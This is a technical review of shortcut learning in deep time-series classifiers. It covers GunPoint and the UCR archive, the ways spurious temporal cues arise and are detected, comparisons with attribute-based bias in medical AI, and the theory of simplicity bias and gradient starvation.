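# Shortcut Learning in Deep Time-Series Classifiers: How Spurious Temporal Features Arise and How They Are Detected

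## Time-series classifiers and what counts as a shortcut

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage trace of a heartbeat or the position of a hand in successive video frames. A time-series classifier is a model that assigns one label to a whole series, such as "healthy" or "ill". Many classifiers are now deep neural networks, which can reach high accuracy by relying on a feature of the recordings that correlates with the label but has no bearing on the task, such as a click that one sensor makes when it switches on. Such a feature is called a shortcut once a model has learned to use it. Most research on shortcuts concerns photographs and text, and *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann et al., 2025) describes the problem in time series as underexplored.

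### GunPoint and the UCR archive

The best-known dataset in the field is GunPoint, which Chotirat Ratanamahatana and Eamonn Keogh made in 2003. Baydogan's *GunPoint* reproduces their description for users of an R package. One woman and one man made two movements in front of a camera in a single session. In one, they drew a replica gun from a hip holster, pointed it at a target for about a second, put it back and let the hand drop. In the other, they pointed with an index finger. Ratanamahatana and Keogh tracked the centre of the right hand and recorded its position along one axis, which gives 150 numbers per movement. The task is to classify each series as gun or finger. The 200 series, 100 from each class, are split into 50 for training and 150 for testing.

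GunPoint is univariate, with a single value at each time step. A smartwatch that records acceleration along three axes produces a multivariate series (an example from *Time Series Classification*, a guide to the Python library aeon).

GunPoint belongs to the UCR archive, the standard public collection for time-series classification. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) traces its growth from sixteen datasets in 2002 to 128 in 2018, with data from heart traces, leaf outlines, spectrographs and household appliances. Each dataset has one fixed split into training and test series, so that other laboratories can reproduce a result exactly. Researchers still use these splits, for example in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026). GunPoint has become easy, and all twelve methods compared in *TimEE* (2026) score between 0.985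 and 1.000 on it. These scores do not show which part of the movement a model relies on.

### How a convolutional network learns from a series

A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the series. A filter is a list of a few weights, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) produce a moving average, while (−1, 2, −1) gives a large number at an isolated spike and almost nothing on a smooth slope. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter responds to its pattern wherever it occurs. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) describes two networks that recur throughout this literature. The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three layers of filters, of lengths 8, 5 and 3, so each value in the last layer depends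 on 14 consecutive time steps. The network then averages each filter's response over the whole series, and a final layer turns the averages into one probability per class. A brief event can still decide the classification. For example, a response of 150 at one step and zero at the other 149 averages to 1, and the final layer can make that 1 decisive. The residual network (ResNet) has nine layers of filters in three blocks, and each value in its last layer depends on 40 time steps. It also adds the input of each block to the block's output through links called shortcut connections, a term unrelated to shortcut learning.

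Training begins with random weights. The network computes class probabilities for each training series, and a loss function measures their error. This is usually cross-entropy, L = −Σ Yⱼ log Ŷⱼ, where Yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and Ŷⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability: 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. The training program averages the loss over the training set, computes the derivative of this average, J, with respect to each weight ω, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces J, ω ← ω − α ∂J/∂ω, where α sets the size of the step. It then repeats the procedure; the FCN is trained for 2,000 passes through the data. The loss depends only on the series, labels and weights, so if a faint hum accompanies every gun draw, weights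 that respond to the hum lower the loss just as weights that respond to the reach for the holster do.

### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and failures

An older name for this behaviour is "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was reading subtle facial expressions of the people who asked them. He could not answer when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name from animal psychology for models that succeed by using an unintended cue. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" in the title of a 2020 article, where a shortcut means an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data.

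The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives a sharper definition. For any task, some features of the input are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious. It may exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which people mostly photograph against water, or it may come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The definition doesn't depend on how strong the correlation is, so even a perfect one can be spurious.

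What counts as spurious therefore depends on the task, as GunPoint illustrates. In 2018 Dau and colleagues asked the two original actors to repeat the recordings, fifteen years on, and built several new datasets from the combined material. In GunPointAgeSpan the classifier must separate gun from finger whatever the year. In GunPointOldVersusYoung it must separate the 2003 session from the 2018 session, so the effects of ageing, cameras and processing become the intended signal. Classifiers do the second task almost perfectly; *Mantis* (2025), on a pre-trained time-series model, reports scores of about 0.995 and above. Classifiers can evidently detect the session, so if all the gun draws had come from 2003 and all the finger-pointing from 2018, they could have separated the two classes without using the gestures. The sex of the actor is harmless in the original data. *A Review and Evaluation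 of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (2022) points out that the man's and the woman's recordings split evenly between the two classes, so the actor's sex carries no information about the label.

The presence of a cue in the data, a model's use of it, and a loss of accuracy when it is gone are separate findings that need different evidence. The recordings and labels are enough to check whether a cue is present. Whether a model uses the cue must be tested for each trained network, since another network trained on the same series may differ. A loss of accuracy shows up only on data that lack the cue, and it may be small if the model has also learned the intended signal. Accuracy can also drop when no shortcut is involved. On FordB, an archive dataset, Kraus and colleagues trained an FCN on unaltered data and measured 0.93 on the training set against 0.76 on the test set,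 a gap they attributed to a known difference between the two sets.

*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025) combines all of this by defining a shortcut feature as one that correlates highly with the label, gives high training accuracy and fails to generalise to the test set. By this definition, a model that depends entirely on a hum has no shortcut if the test recordings also contain the hum, a problem the survey's definition avoids.

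### Where a temporal shortcut sits

Temporal shortcuts differ in where they lie in the series, and the location decides which detection methods have a chance of finding them.

A point shortcut occupies one time step or a very short stretch, such as a click at the start of every recording of one class. When Ibarra and colleagues planted a spike of this kind in GunPoint's training data, the accuracy of a ResNet fell from 90% to 49%. An interval shortcut takes up a longer stretch. Kraus and colleagues found one in sensor curves from a metal press, where the task is to recognise defective runs. Certain stretches of the curve change with the speed of the press, which has no effect on the quality of the parts. A classifier can still use them to predict the label if the defective and normal runs in the training data were at different speeds.

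A frequency shortcut has no specific location in time. If one of two machines stands near a motor with a steady hum, every recording of that machine contains the hum from start to finish, so deleting any one stretch leaves the hum in the rest.

Slow changes and constant offsets can also act as shortcuts. Suppose a sensor's readings creep upwards as it warms up over the day. If technicians recorded one class in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the creep reveals the label, creating a drift shortcut. Dau and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate a constant offset. A classifier could gain a little accuracy on GunPoint from the absolute height of the hand, but it would fail badly the following week if the camera zoomed in or the actress wore high heels. For this reason, they z-normalised most of the archive, rescaling each series to mean zero and standard deviation one.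 Normalisation removes offset and scale but leaves any slope, hum or spike within the series.

Finally, the length of a recording can be the cue. The GesturePebble datasets contain smartwatch recordings of gestures that vary in length, and the archive's maintainers pad the shorter ones with empty values. If one gesture usually takes longer than another, the amount of padding predicts the label. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues instead used interpolation to stretch every series in their multivariate datasets to the length of the longest. But a stretched series is smoother than one that was originally long, and a filter can detect this. Whether duration is spurious again depends on the task, since a slow gesture may be a different gesture.

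These kinds overlap. Raising one value in a normalised series of 150 steps from 0 to 10 increases the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.29. Normalising again then shrinks the other values by about 22%, so a cue at a single point also changes the scale of the rest of the series.

Shortcuts in time series are, as Kraus and colleagues put it, "often less apparent" than in images. Anyone can see that the cows in a set of photographs all stand on grass, and that grass is not part of a cow, but a plotted curve has no such recognisable parts. The intended signal may be just as hard to see. In the archive's Freezer datasets, two household freezers differ mainly in how fast power demand falls in a short region after the fiftieth data point. A viewer who noticed that difference without knowing about compressors could well mistake it for an artefact. Knowing how the recordings were made would help,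 but Dau and colleagues concede that the archive's older datasets are poorly documented.

### Why a random test split hides the shortcut

Machine-learning models are normally tested on data they did not see in training. This detects memorisation, but it does not detect a shortcut when the test series are drawn at random from the same recordings as the training series. If two classes are equal in size and the hum occurs in a share p of the first and a share q of the second, the rule "hum means first class, silence means second" is right in (p + 1 − q)/2 of all cases. A random split leaves p and q the same in both parts, apart from chance, so with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05 the rule scores about 95% in both training and testing. A larger test set only makes that estimate more precise, and another random split gives about the same figure. If the hum later occurs in half of the recordings of each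 class, the rule is right only half the time.

Fixed splits can have the same weakness. All 200 GunPoint series come from one session, so anything peculiar to that day appears in both the training and test sets. Dau and colleagues recommend pooling small datasets and re-splitting them at random to address chance differences between results, but they make an exception for EthanolLevel, a dataset for detecting counterfeit whisky by its alcohol content. Its creators kept each bottle type on one side of the split because a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise the bottle.

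Splitting by bottle, person or session is the better test, though its effect on results varies. GesturePebbleZ1 has the same four people in training and test, recorded in different sessions, while GesturePebbleZ2 has two people in training and the other two in test. The archive's simple baseline methods did worse on GesturePebbleZ2. Among the twelve methods in *TimEE*, results on the two versions differ by less than 0.02, in no consistent direction. This suggests that personal habits of movement matter little to current classifiers on this task, though four people are a small sample. A split by group also exposes only cues that vary between groups. If each class was recorded in its own session, no split of the existing data can separate class from session, and new recordings are needed.

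### Input gradients and attributions

Several detection methods examine the model itself using input gradients and attributions. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss or the model's output with respect to each input value, and it measures how much the result would change if that value changed slightly. An attribution is a score for how much a time step or frequency influenced the output for a given series. The two are related but can give conflicting results.

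For example, a model with three time steps might compute the score z = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ and convert it to a probability for class 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a class-1 series with the values 2, 1 and −1, the score is 1.7 and the probability is 0.85. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each value is −(1 − 0.85) times that value's weight. The attributions in the table follow the version of integrated gradients in Kraus and colleagues, which averages the gradient of the output along a straight path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual series and multiplies it by the absolute distance travelled.

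| Time step | Value | Weight | Input gradient of the loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.124 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.031 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.015 | 0.1 |

The first time step accounts for 73% of the summed gradient, ignoring signs, and 84% of the summed attribution. Ibarra and colleagues base a detection measure, the SAG score, on how concentrated the gradient is. If the first value is set to zero, as in a series without the spike, its attribution drops to zero because it contributed nothing to this output. Its gradient remains the largest of the three because the model would still react if a spike appeared. Neither quantity separates a shortcut from a well-learned signal. If the first time step were when the hand reaches for the holster, the same numbers would describe a good classifier.

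## How shortcuts inside a signal differ from bias tied to recorded attributes

An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's voltage over time, is usually stored in a hospital database with facts about the patient, such as age, sex and ward. If a classifier's errors depend on one of these facts, the classifier has attribute-based bias, and an auditor can group its predictions by that fact and compare the groups. Researchers have good tools for measuring this bias, but nearly all of them need a database column that records the group each recording belongs to. Databases usually have no such column for a shortcut inside the signal, such as a stray click.

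### Comparing errors between groups

Let *Y* be the label and *A* an attribute. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of text classifiers, calls a label *y* and an attribute value *a* spuriously correlated when P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Age meets this condition for most diseases, including those that ageing helps to cause, so the inequality alone cannot establish that an association is spurious in the task-based sense of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*.

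Suppose two hospitals contribute 500 ECGs each. In hospital 1, 80% of the patients are ill, and in hospital 2 only 20% are, so P(ill | hospital 1) = 0.8 while P(ill) = 0.5. A classifier that leans on some trace of the hospital might produce these results:

| Group | Recordings | Classified as ill | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, ill | 400 | 380 | 380 | 95% |
| Hospital 1, healthy | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
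| Hospital 2, ill | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| Hospital 2, healthy | 400 | 20 | 380 | 95% |

Overall accuracy is 88%, and it is also 88% within each hospital, so comparing the two hospitals shows no difference. The problem appears only when the data are grouped by both attribute and label. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of these groups, here 60%. A low value doesn't prove a model uses a shortcut, and a model without one may score lower than a model with one. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (2026), a paper on cancer models, describes earlier work in which the fairer models had lower worst-group accuracy.

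Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. The classifier labels 84% of the patients in hospital 1 and 16% of those in hospital 2 as ill, a gap of 68 percentage points. But even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 60 points, because the share of patients who are ill differs by that much between the hospitals. Separation avoids this problem by comparing error rates among patients with the same true label. The classifier detects 95% of the ill patients in hospital 1 and 60% in hospital 2, and it wrongly labels 40% of the healthy patients in hospital 1 and 5% in hospital 2 as ill. Both gaps are 35 points, and both would be zero for a perfect classifier.

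Demographic parity has also performed poorly at detecting shortcuts. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested the demographic-parity detector in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software package with more than 20 shortcut detectors, on artificial embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs). It reported a shortcut every time, even when the embeddings contained no difference between the groups.

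### Shortcut testing in medical images

A performance gap between groups can arise without any shortcut. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* reports results for an ECG classifier by age and sex. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.911 for young men and 0.868 for women over 75. The paper attributes the high scores for younger patients to their larger number of normal ECGs and simpler wave shapes. If that is right, older patients' ECGs are harder to classify.

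Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. They trained a network to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They froze the layers that turn an image into features and trained a linear model to predict the patient's age from those features. Its average error was 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 for guessing the average age every time. The effusion network had therefore encoded some information about age, although age had played no part in its training.

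Brown and colleagues then varied this encoding by adding a second output that predicts age and multiplying its gradient by a chosen factor before it reached the shared features. A positive factor strengthens the age information in the features, while a negative factor reverses the gradient and so reduces that information. With 25 factors and five random starts for each, they obtained 125 networks that differed in how strongly they encoded age.

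To measure separation for each network, they fitted one logistic curve to the predictions for ill patients and another to those for healthy patients, with age as the input, and averaged the absolute slopes. A slope of s corresponds to a factor of e^(10s) per decade of age, so a value of 0.02 means performance changes by about 22% per decade. If separation gets worse as the encoding of age gets stronger, they conclude that the network uses age as a shortcut.

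In the original data, patients with effusion were on average only three years older than the others. The rank correlation between the age predictor's error and separation was −0.224 (p = 0.016), a weak sign of a shortcut. The correlation is negative because a smaller error means age is encoded more strongly. Brown and colleagues then selectively removed patients until the age difference was 11.2 years, and the correlation strengthened to −0.668. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant. They also found a shortcut through race in a classifier for enlarged hearts, where some of the altered networks were fairer and just as accurate.

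How well a network's features predicted age was a poor guide to how much the network used age. Among networks whose features predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the biased data.

The least certain result concerns acne. In a skin-image classifier, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and it detected acne less well in older patients. The shortcut test gave a correlation of −0.177 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. But the result is better read as inconclusive, because −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a detection for effusion, and the test doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is.

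Later work keeps the distinction between encoding an attribute and using it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) drops the retraining and analyses finished image models, which takes less computation but provides only correlational evidence. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examines foundation models for chest X-rays, which are large pre-trained networks that serve many tasks. It measures how well a linear model can predict each demographic attribute from the embeddings of 15,000 patients, and relates this to the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between groups in how often ill patients are classified as healthy. It also compares this gap before and after erasing information from the embeddings. Cajas and colleagues combine the results of many detectors. On one chest X-ray dataset, between three and five of their ten usable detectors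 flagged the patient's sex, depending on the network. All of this work is on images, and Brown and colleagues name the lack of demographic data as a problem for future research.

### When the cue has no name

The formal definition applies unchanged to a click in a signal. The attribute A can be 1 when a series contains the click and 0 when it does not, and Ravuru and Srivastava explicitly allow unobserved attributes. The definition is difficult to use in practice because the auditor doesn't know that A exists.

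Audits usually start from a list of possible sources of bias. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which presents an auditing method for many types of data, checks skin images for associations with age, sex, skin colour, year and image size, among other things. For predictions of death in intensive care, its list includes ethnicity and type of insurance. Such an audit could not detect a click in the blood-pressure trace unless someone had already added it to the list.

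Listing every possible cue does not work well either. A series of 150 steps has 150 × 151 / 2 = 11,325 contiguous stretches, and each could hold a spike, a slope or a change in noise. Even if none were related to the label, testing each stretch once at the 5% level would flag about 570 by chance. In GunPoint, many stretches also correlate with the label for a good reason, because the hand reaches for the holster there. A stricter threshold would remove the chance findings but would still flag both the holster movement and the click, without distinguishing between them.

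For text, Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search. A language model proposes patterns and writes code for each one that returns true or false for any given text, so each pattern becomes a column. They used these columns to correct a classifier on a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, and matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that an earlier method had reached with hand-labelled groups. Similar code could check a time series, for example whether its first value is above 5. Text is easier, though, because a suspicious word like "never" is already a unit that a person or a language model can name, while an odd stretch of a sensor curve has to be noticed before anyone can describe it.

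Even a named cue is hard to test if it appears in every sample of one class and no sample of the other. To check whether a model relies on a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava first look at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the cue matches the label perfectly, there are no such texts. Two of the four groups in a table like the one above are then empty, and a network that uses only the click scores 100% in the other two. Ibarra and colleagues created this situation when they planted a spike in every training series of the positive class. The *UNMASK* procedure also has an optional filter that discards patterns found in nearly all examples of a label, on the assumption that they are part of what the label means. That assumption would be correct for the reach to the holster, but the filter would also discard a shortcut like the click.

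Shortcut testing has the same weakness. Training its second output requires labels showing which samples contain the cue. If the cue matches the class perfectly, both outputs have identical training labels, so reversing the gradient of one removes the information the other needs.

A few counterexamples help only a little. If a model's true accuracy in a rare group is 60% and the test set has five recordings from that group, the model will get all five right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and its accuracy in that group will look perfect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts in image classifiers, using small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. They found that the validation data held too few minority samples to choose reliably between models. Most of the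 methods also needed group labels, which they say are rarely available in practice.

### Attributes that leave a trace

The two problems overlap, since a network that receives only an X-ray or an ECG can respond to a patient's age only through something in that input. The overlap is especially clear with devices. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used breast scans with more than 100 recorded features. For one feature at a time, they built training and validation sets in which all images with a tumour had one value and all those without had another. They then tested the networks on randomly chosen patients.

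When the scanner's magnetic field strength perfectly matched the label in training, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) was 99% accurate in validation and 52% accurate in testing. It had learned to classify every 1.5-tesla image as showing a tumour and every 3-tesla image as tumour-free, although the two kinds look the same to the eye. When ethnicity perfectly matched the label instead, test accuracy was 72%, against 77% for a network trained on a random sample of similar size. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Field strength affects the whole image, and ethnicity is presumably much harder for a network to read from a scan.

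The metal press studied by Kraus and colleagues is the equivalent for time series, because its speed alters the sensor curves and is also recorded for each run. When normal and defective training runs had different speeds, their convolutional network reached an accuracy of 0.99 in training but only 0.66 in testing. Because they knew the speeds, they could build a training set with normal and defective runs at the same speed, and test accuracy rose to 0.95. Without the speed records, the curves would have been just as misleading, and they would have had no direct way to make this comparison. The same applies to recording sessions in EEG (brain activity measured at the scalp), if the files keep the session number.

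The two problems therefore differ mostly in what the people who collected the data recorded. Either can occur without the other. If a click accompanies the positive class equally often in men and women, young and old, a model that relies on it shows no performance gap between these groups but still fails when the click disappears. Brown and colleagues would not count this as a shortcut, because they define one as an effect of an attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Conversely, a classifier may do worse on elderly patients simply because their ECGs are harder to read.

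Ibarra and colleagues write that existing research on shortcuts in time series often relies on external attributes such as age group or gender, and they present their own work as a move away from this. However, the study they cite, by Brown and colleagues, used X-rays and skin images rather than time series. Kraus and colleagues had also already planted class-specific patterns and frequencies in series from the UCR archive, without using any external attribute, in the first version of their paper in February 2024. Ibarra and colleagues' narrower claim is better supported. They say that nobody had demonstrated shortcuts at a single point in time-series classifiers, or detected them from the training data and the model alone. The correction method of Kraus and colleagues needs a person to mark the suspicious part of the signal first.

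## Theory: why training favours the easy cue

A network can come to rely on a spurious cue for two reasons, both listed in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. The cue may predict the label better than the intended signal in the training data, so any method that minimises training error ought to use it. Or the cue may only be easier to learn, and the network relies on it even though the intended signal predicts the label at least as well. A linear classifier small enough to solve by hand shows the difference between the two reasons.

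### One spike in a hundred points

In a simple example, each series has 100 points and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Each point equals 0.1y plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so the intended signal is a slight upward shift of the positive class. The classifier multiplies each point by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "positive" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes.

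Without a shortcut, all points are equally informative and the best rule adds them up. The sum has mean 10y and standard deviation √100 = 10, so each class mean lies one standard deviation from the threshold of zero. The rule is right in Φ(1) = 84% of cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now suppose every positive training series has a spike of height 3 added to its first point. When all weights are zero, the model gives every series a probability of 0.5, and the gradient for the weight of point t is −½ times the average of y·xₜ. At an ordinary point that average is 0.1, so the gradient has size 0.05. The first point has mean 3.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, so the average is (3.1 + 0.1)/2 = 1.6 and the gradient has size 0.8. The first training step therefore changes the first point's weight 16 times as much as any other.

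With unlimited data, training converges to weights equal to the differences between the class means, 3.2 at the spike and 0.2 elsewhere, with a threshold of 3.2 × 1.5 = 4.8. The distance between the class means is √(3.2² + 99 × 0.2²) = 3.77. Half of this is 1.88 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.88) = 97%.

If the spike is absent at test time, nothing changes for the negative series. A positive series now has an average total of 3.2 × 0.1 + 99 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.3, which is 2.5 below the threshold. The total has a standard deviation of 3.77, so only Φ(−2.5/3.77) = 25% of positives are classified correctly. With a spike of height 10, the spike's weight is 10.2, the threshold is 51 and the standard deviation is 10.4. A positive series without the spike then averages 3.0, which is 4.6 standard deviations below the threshold.

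| Training data | Test data | Positives correct | Negatives correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | No spike | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Spike of 3 | Spike of 3 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Spike of 3 | No spike | 25% | 97% | 61% |
| Spike of 10 | Spike of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spike of 10 | No spike | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The weights of the other 99 points are 0.2 whether or not the training data contain the spike. The classifier has learned the intended signal in full, and it fails because a missing spike counts as strong evidence for the negative class. With the spike of 3, moving the threshold from 4.8 to 0 would raise accuracy on unspiked series from 61% to 73%.

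Only the first cause operates here. Using the spike alone classifies Φ(1.6) = 95% of the training cases correctly, compared with 84% for all the other points together. The classifier combines the two with optimal weights.

The second cause is the scale of the input. If we remove the spike and multiply the first point by 30, signal and noise alike, as if one sensor reported in smaller units, that point still predicts the label in only 54% of cases, like any other single point. But its initial gradient is now 1.5 instead of 0.05, so after one step the total consists almost entirely of that point's noise, and accuracy is 54%. A linear classifier recovers if training continues for long enough, because its loss has a single minimum, where the weight of the rescaled point is 0.2/30. It is harder to explain why a similar preference can persist to the end of training in a neural network.

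Some published conditions combine the two causes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with an intended feature of strength β_c, which always matches the label, and a spurious feature of strength β_s, which matches it with probability α. The spurious feature dominates if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, a condition that compares the two features' gradients at zero weights. For example, a spurious feature that matches the label 95% of the time dominates if it is more than about 11% stronger than the intended feature.

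### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines how easy a feature is by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If ill patients have high heart rates and healthy patients have low ones, the classifier needs one piece, a single threshold. If healthy rates lie in the middle and ill ones at both extremes, it needs two.

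Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Each input has d values. The first two each predict the label perfectly, but separating the classes takes one threshold on the first value and two on the second. The rest are noise. With small random starting weights, fixed output weights and the hinge loss (which stops penalising a case once it is classified correctly by a set margin), the network reaches near-perfect test accuracy in a few gradient steps. By then each unit's weight on the first value is about 2/√k in size, while its weight on the second is at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d) and has hardly moved from its starting value.

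The experiment that best isolates ease of learning made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. The simple feature was correct 95% of the time, while several features that each required six cuts were always correct. Fully connected networks reached about 95% test accuracy, and shuffling the simple feature between cases reduced this to 50%. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the others and reached 100%. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the result.

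This is strong evidence that ease can outweigh predictive power, though only for artificial data. In other tests, where every feature predicted the label perfectly, Shah and colleagues found the same preference for easy features in convolutional networks and in a GRU, a network that processes a sequence step by step. But those inputs were randomly rotated vectors with no time order. Their remaining tests used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph.

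Counting cuts also works only when the features are already known. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a general definition for networks with one hidden layer. Roughly, such a network is simple if projecting its inputs onto a few directions hardly changes its output.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) relates the features a network learns to the size of its training set. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of the rule plus the corrections for its errors. A rule that is right 95% of the time needs 0.286 bits of correction per label. If the perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description only after about 3,500 series. On the 50 training series of GunPoint, it would save only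 14 bits of corrections. A cue that matches every training label needs no corrections, so more data of the same kind would never displace it. In the paper's experiments, networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order.

### Gradient starvation

A second account, called gradient starvation, is that once a network has learned the easy feature, little gradient remains for learning others. In logistic training, each series contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its margin, the score multiplied by the correct label. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.0067 once the margin reaches 5. If a spike alone produces that margin, every other value in the series then has about 1/75 of its initial influence on the weights. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which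 describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a theorem. They assume a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters throughout training, which researchers call the neural tangent kernel regime. They then split the network's gradients on the training set into independent directions, which they call features. Each has a strength s and a final response z*, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

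dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger first feature leads to less use of the second. They prove this for two classes and two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples, under cross-entropy with weight decay.

The spike example shows that starvation is not inevitable. The ordinary weights eventually reach 0.2 because the classes overlap and some training series always remain hard to classify. With the spike of 10, which separates the classes almost completely, the weights take a very long time to reach that value.

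As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with spectral decoupling, a penalty on the network's squared output that discourages very large margins. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, where colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% with ordinary training to 68.4%. The network still classified blank coloured images by colour, but less confidently, so the penalty had not removed the shortcut but had allowed the network to use shape as well. The test does not isolate starvation, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The digit's shape could therefore predict at most 75% of them, which made colour the better predictor in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings with access to the test data. On photographs of faces, where the task was to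 recognise blond hair and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, the penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 40% to 83%.

Assuming a nearly linear network is a serious limitation because such a network cannot develop new features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each of their inputs has d values of ±1 and is labelled positive when the first two values differ, so neither of those values predicts the label alone. The third value matches the label in all but a small share λ of inputs. They train both layers of a ReLU network by ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss.

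At first the weight on the third value grows exponentially. Large margins on the majority of cases then slow all further learning, and the intended signal stays suppressed. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on cases that follow the cue and to 0 on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the intended rule without the cue. For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports, from work that includes coloured digits, that noise in the data and in the optimisation also shifts the balance between rule and cue, so a short training run may be a poor guide to the final one.

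### Predictivity against availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two causes, predictivity and availability, independently. Predictivity is the probability ρ that the sign of a feature matches the label. They raised availability by multiplying a feature by a factor a, and lowered it by passing the feature through nonlinear transformations. Even the best classifier makes some use of a correlated shortcut, so they defined shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

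In the main experiments, the intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. Amplifying a less predictive shortcut enough made networks rely more on it, for example when the shortcut was correct 85% of the time and 64 times as large. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones.

Their theory again uses very wide networks with one hidden layer, and adds small variation within each class and a polynomial approximation of the ReLU. They measure sensitivity ζ by rescaling a feature and observing how the learned function changes. For linear networks, the sensitivities to the two features are equal. For ReLU networks,

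|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = K(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²),

where K is positive and μ, the distance of each class mean from zero, increases with predictivity. Accuracies of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and 1.04, so by this formula a scale advantage of 24% is enough to outweigh the difference. The formula gives the direction of the bias and says little about its size, because the sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards.

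Hermann and colleagues tested the idea only on vectors and images. Given two shapes, a ResNet relied more on the one that covered more pixels, even if it was less predictive. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background made the network better at recognising birds in front of the wrong background. The closest equivalent in a time series is a cue that lasts longer or has a larger amplitude, but they did not test this.

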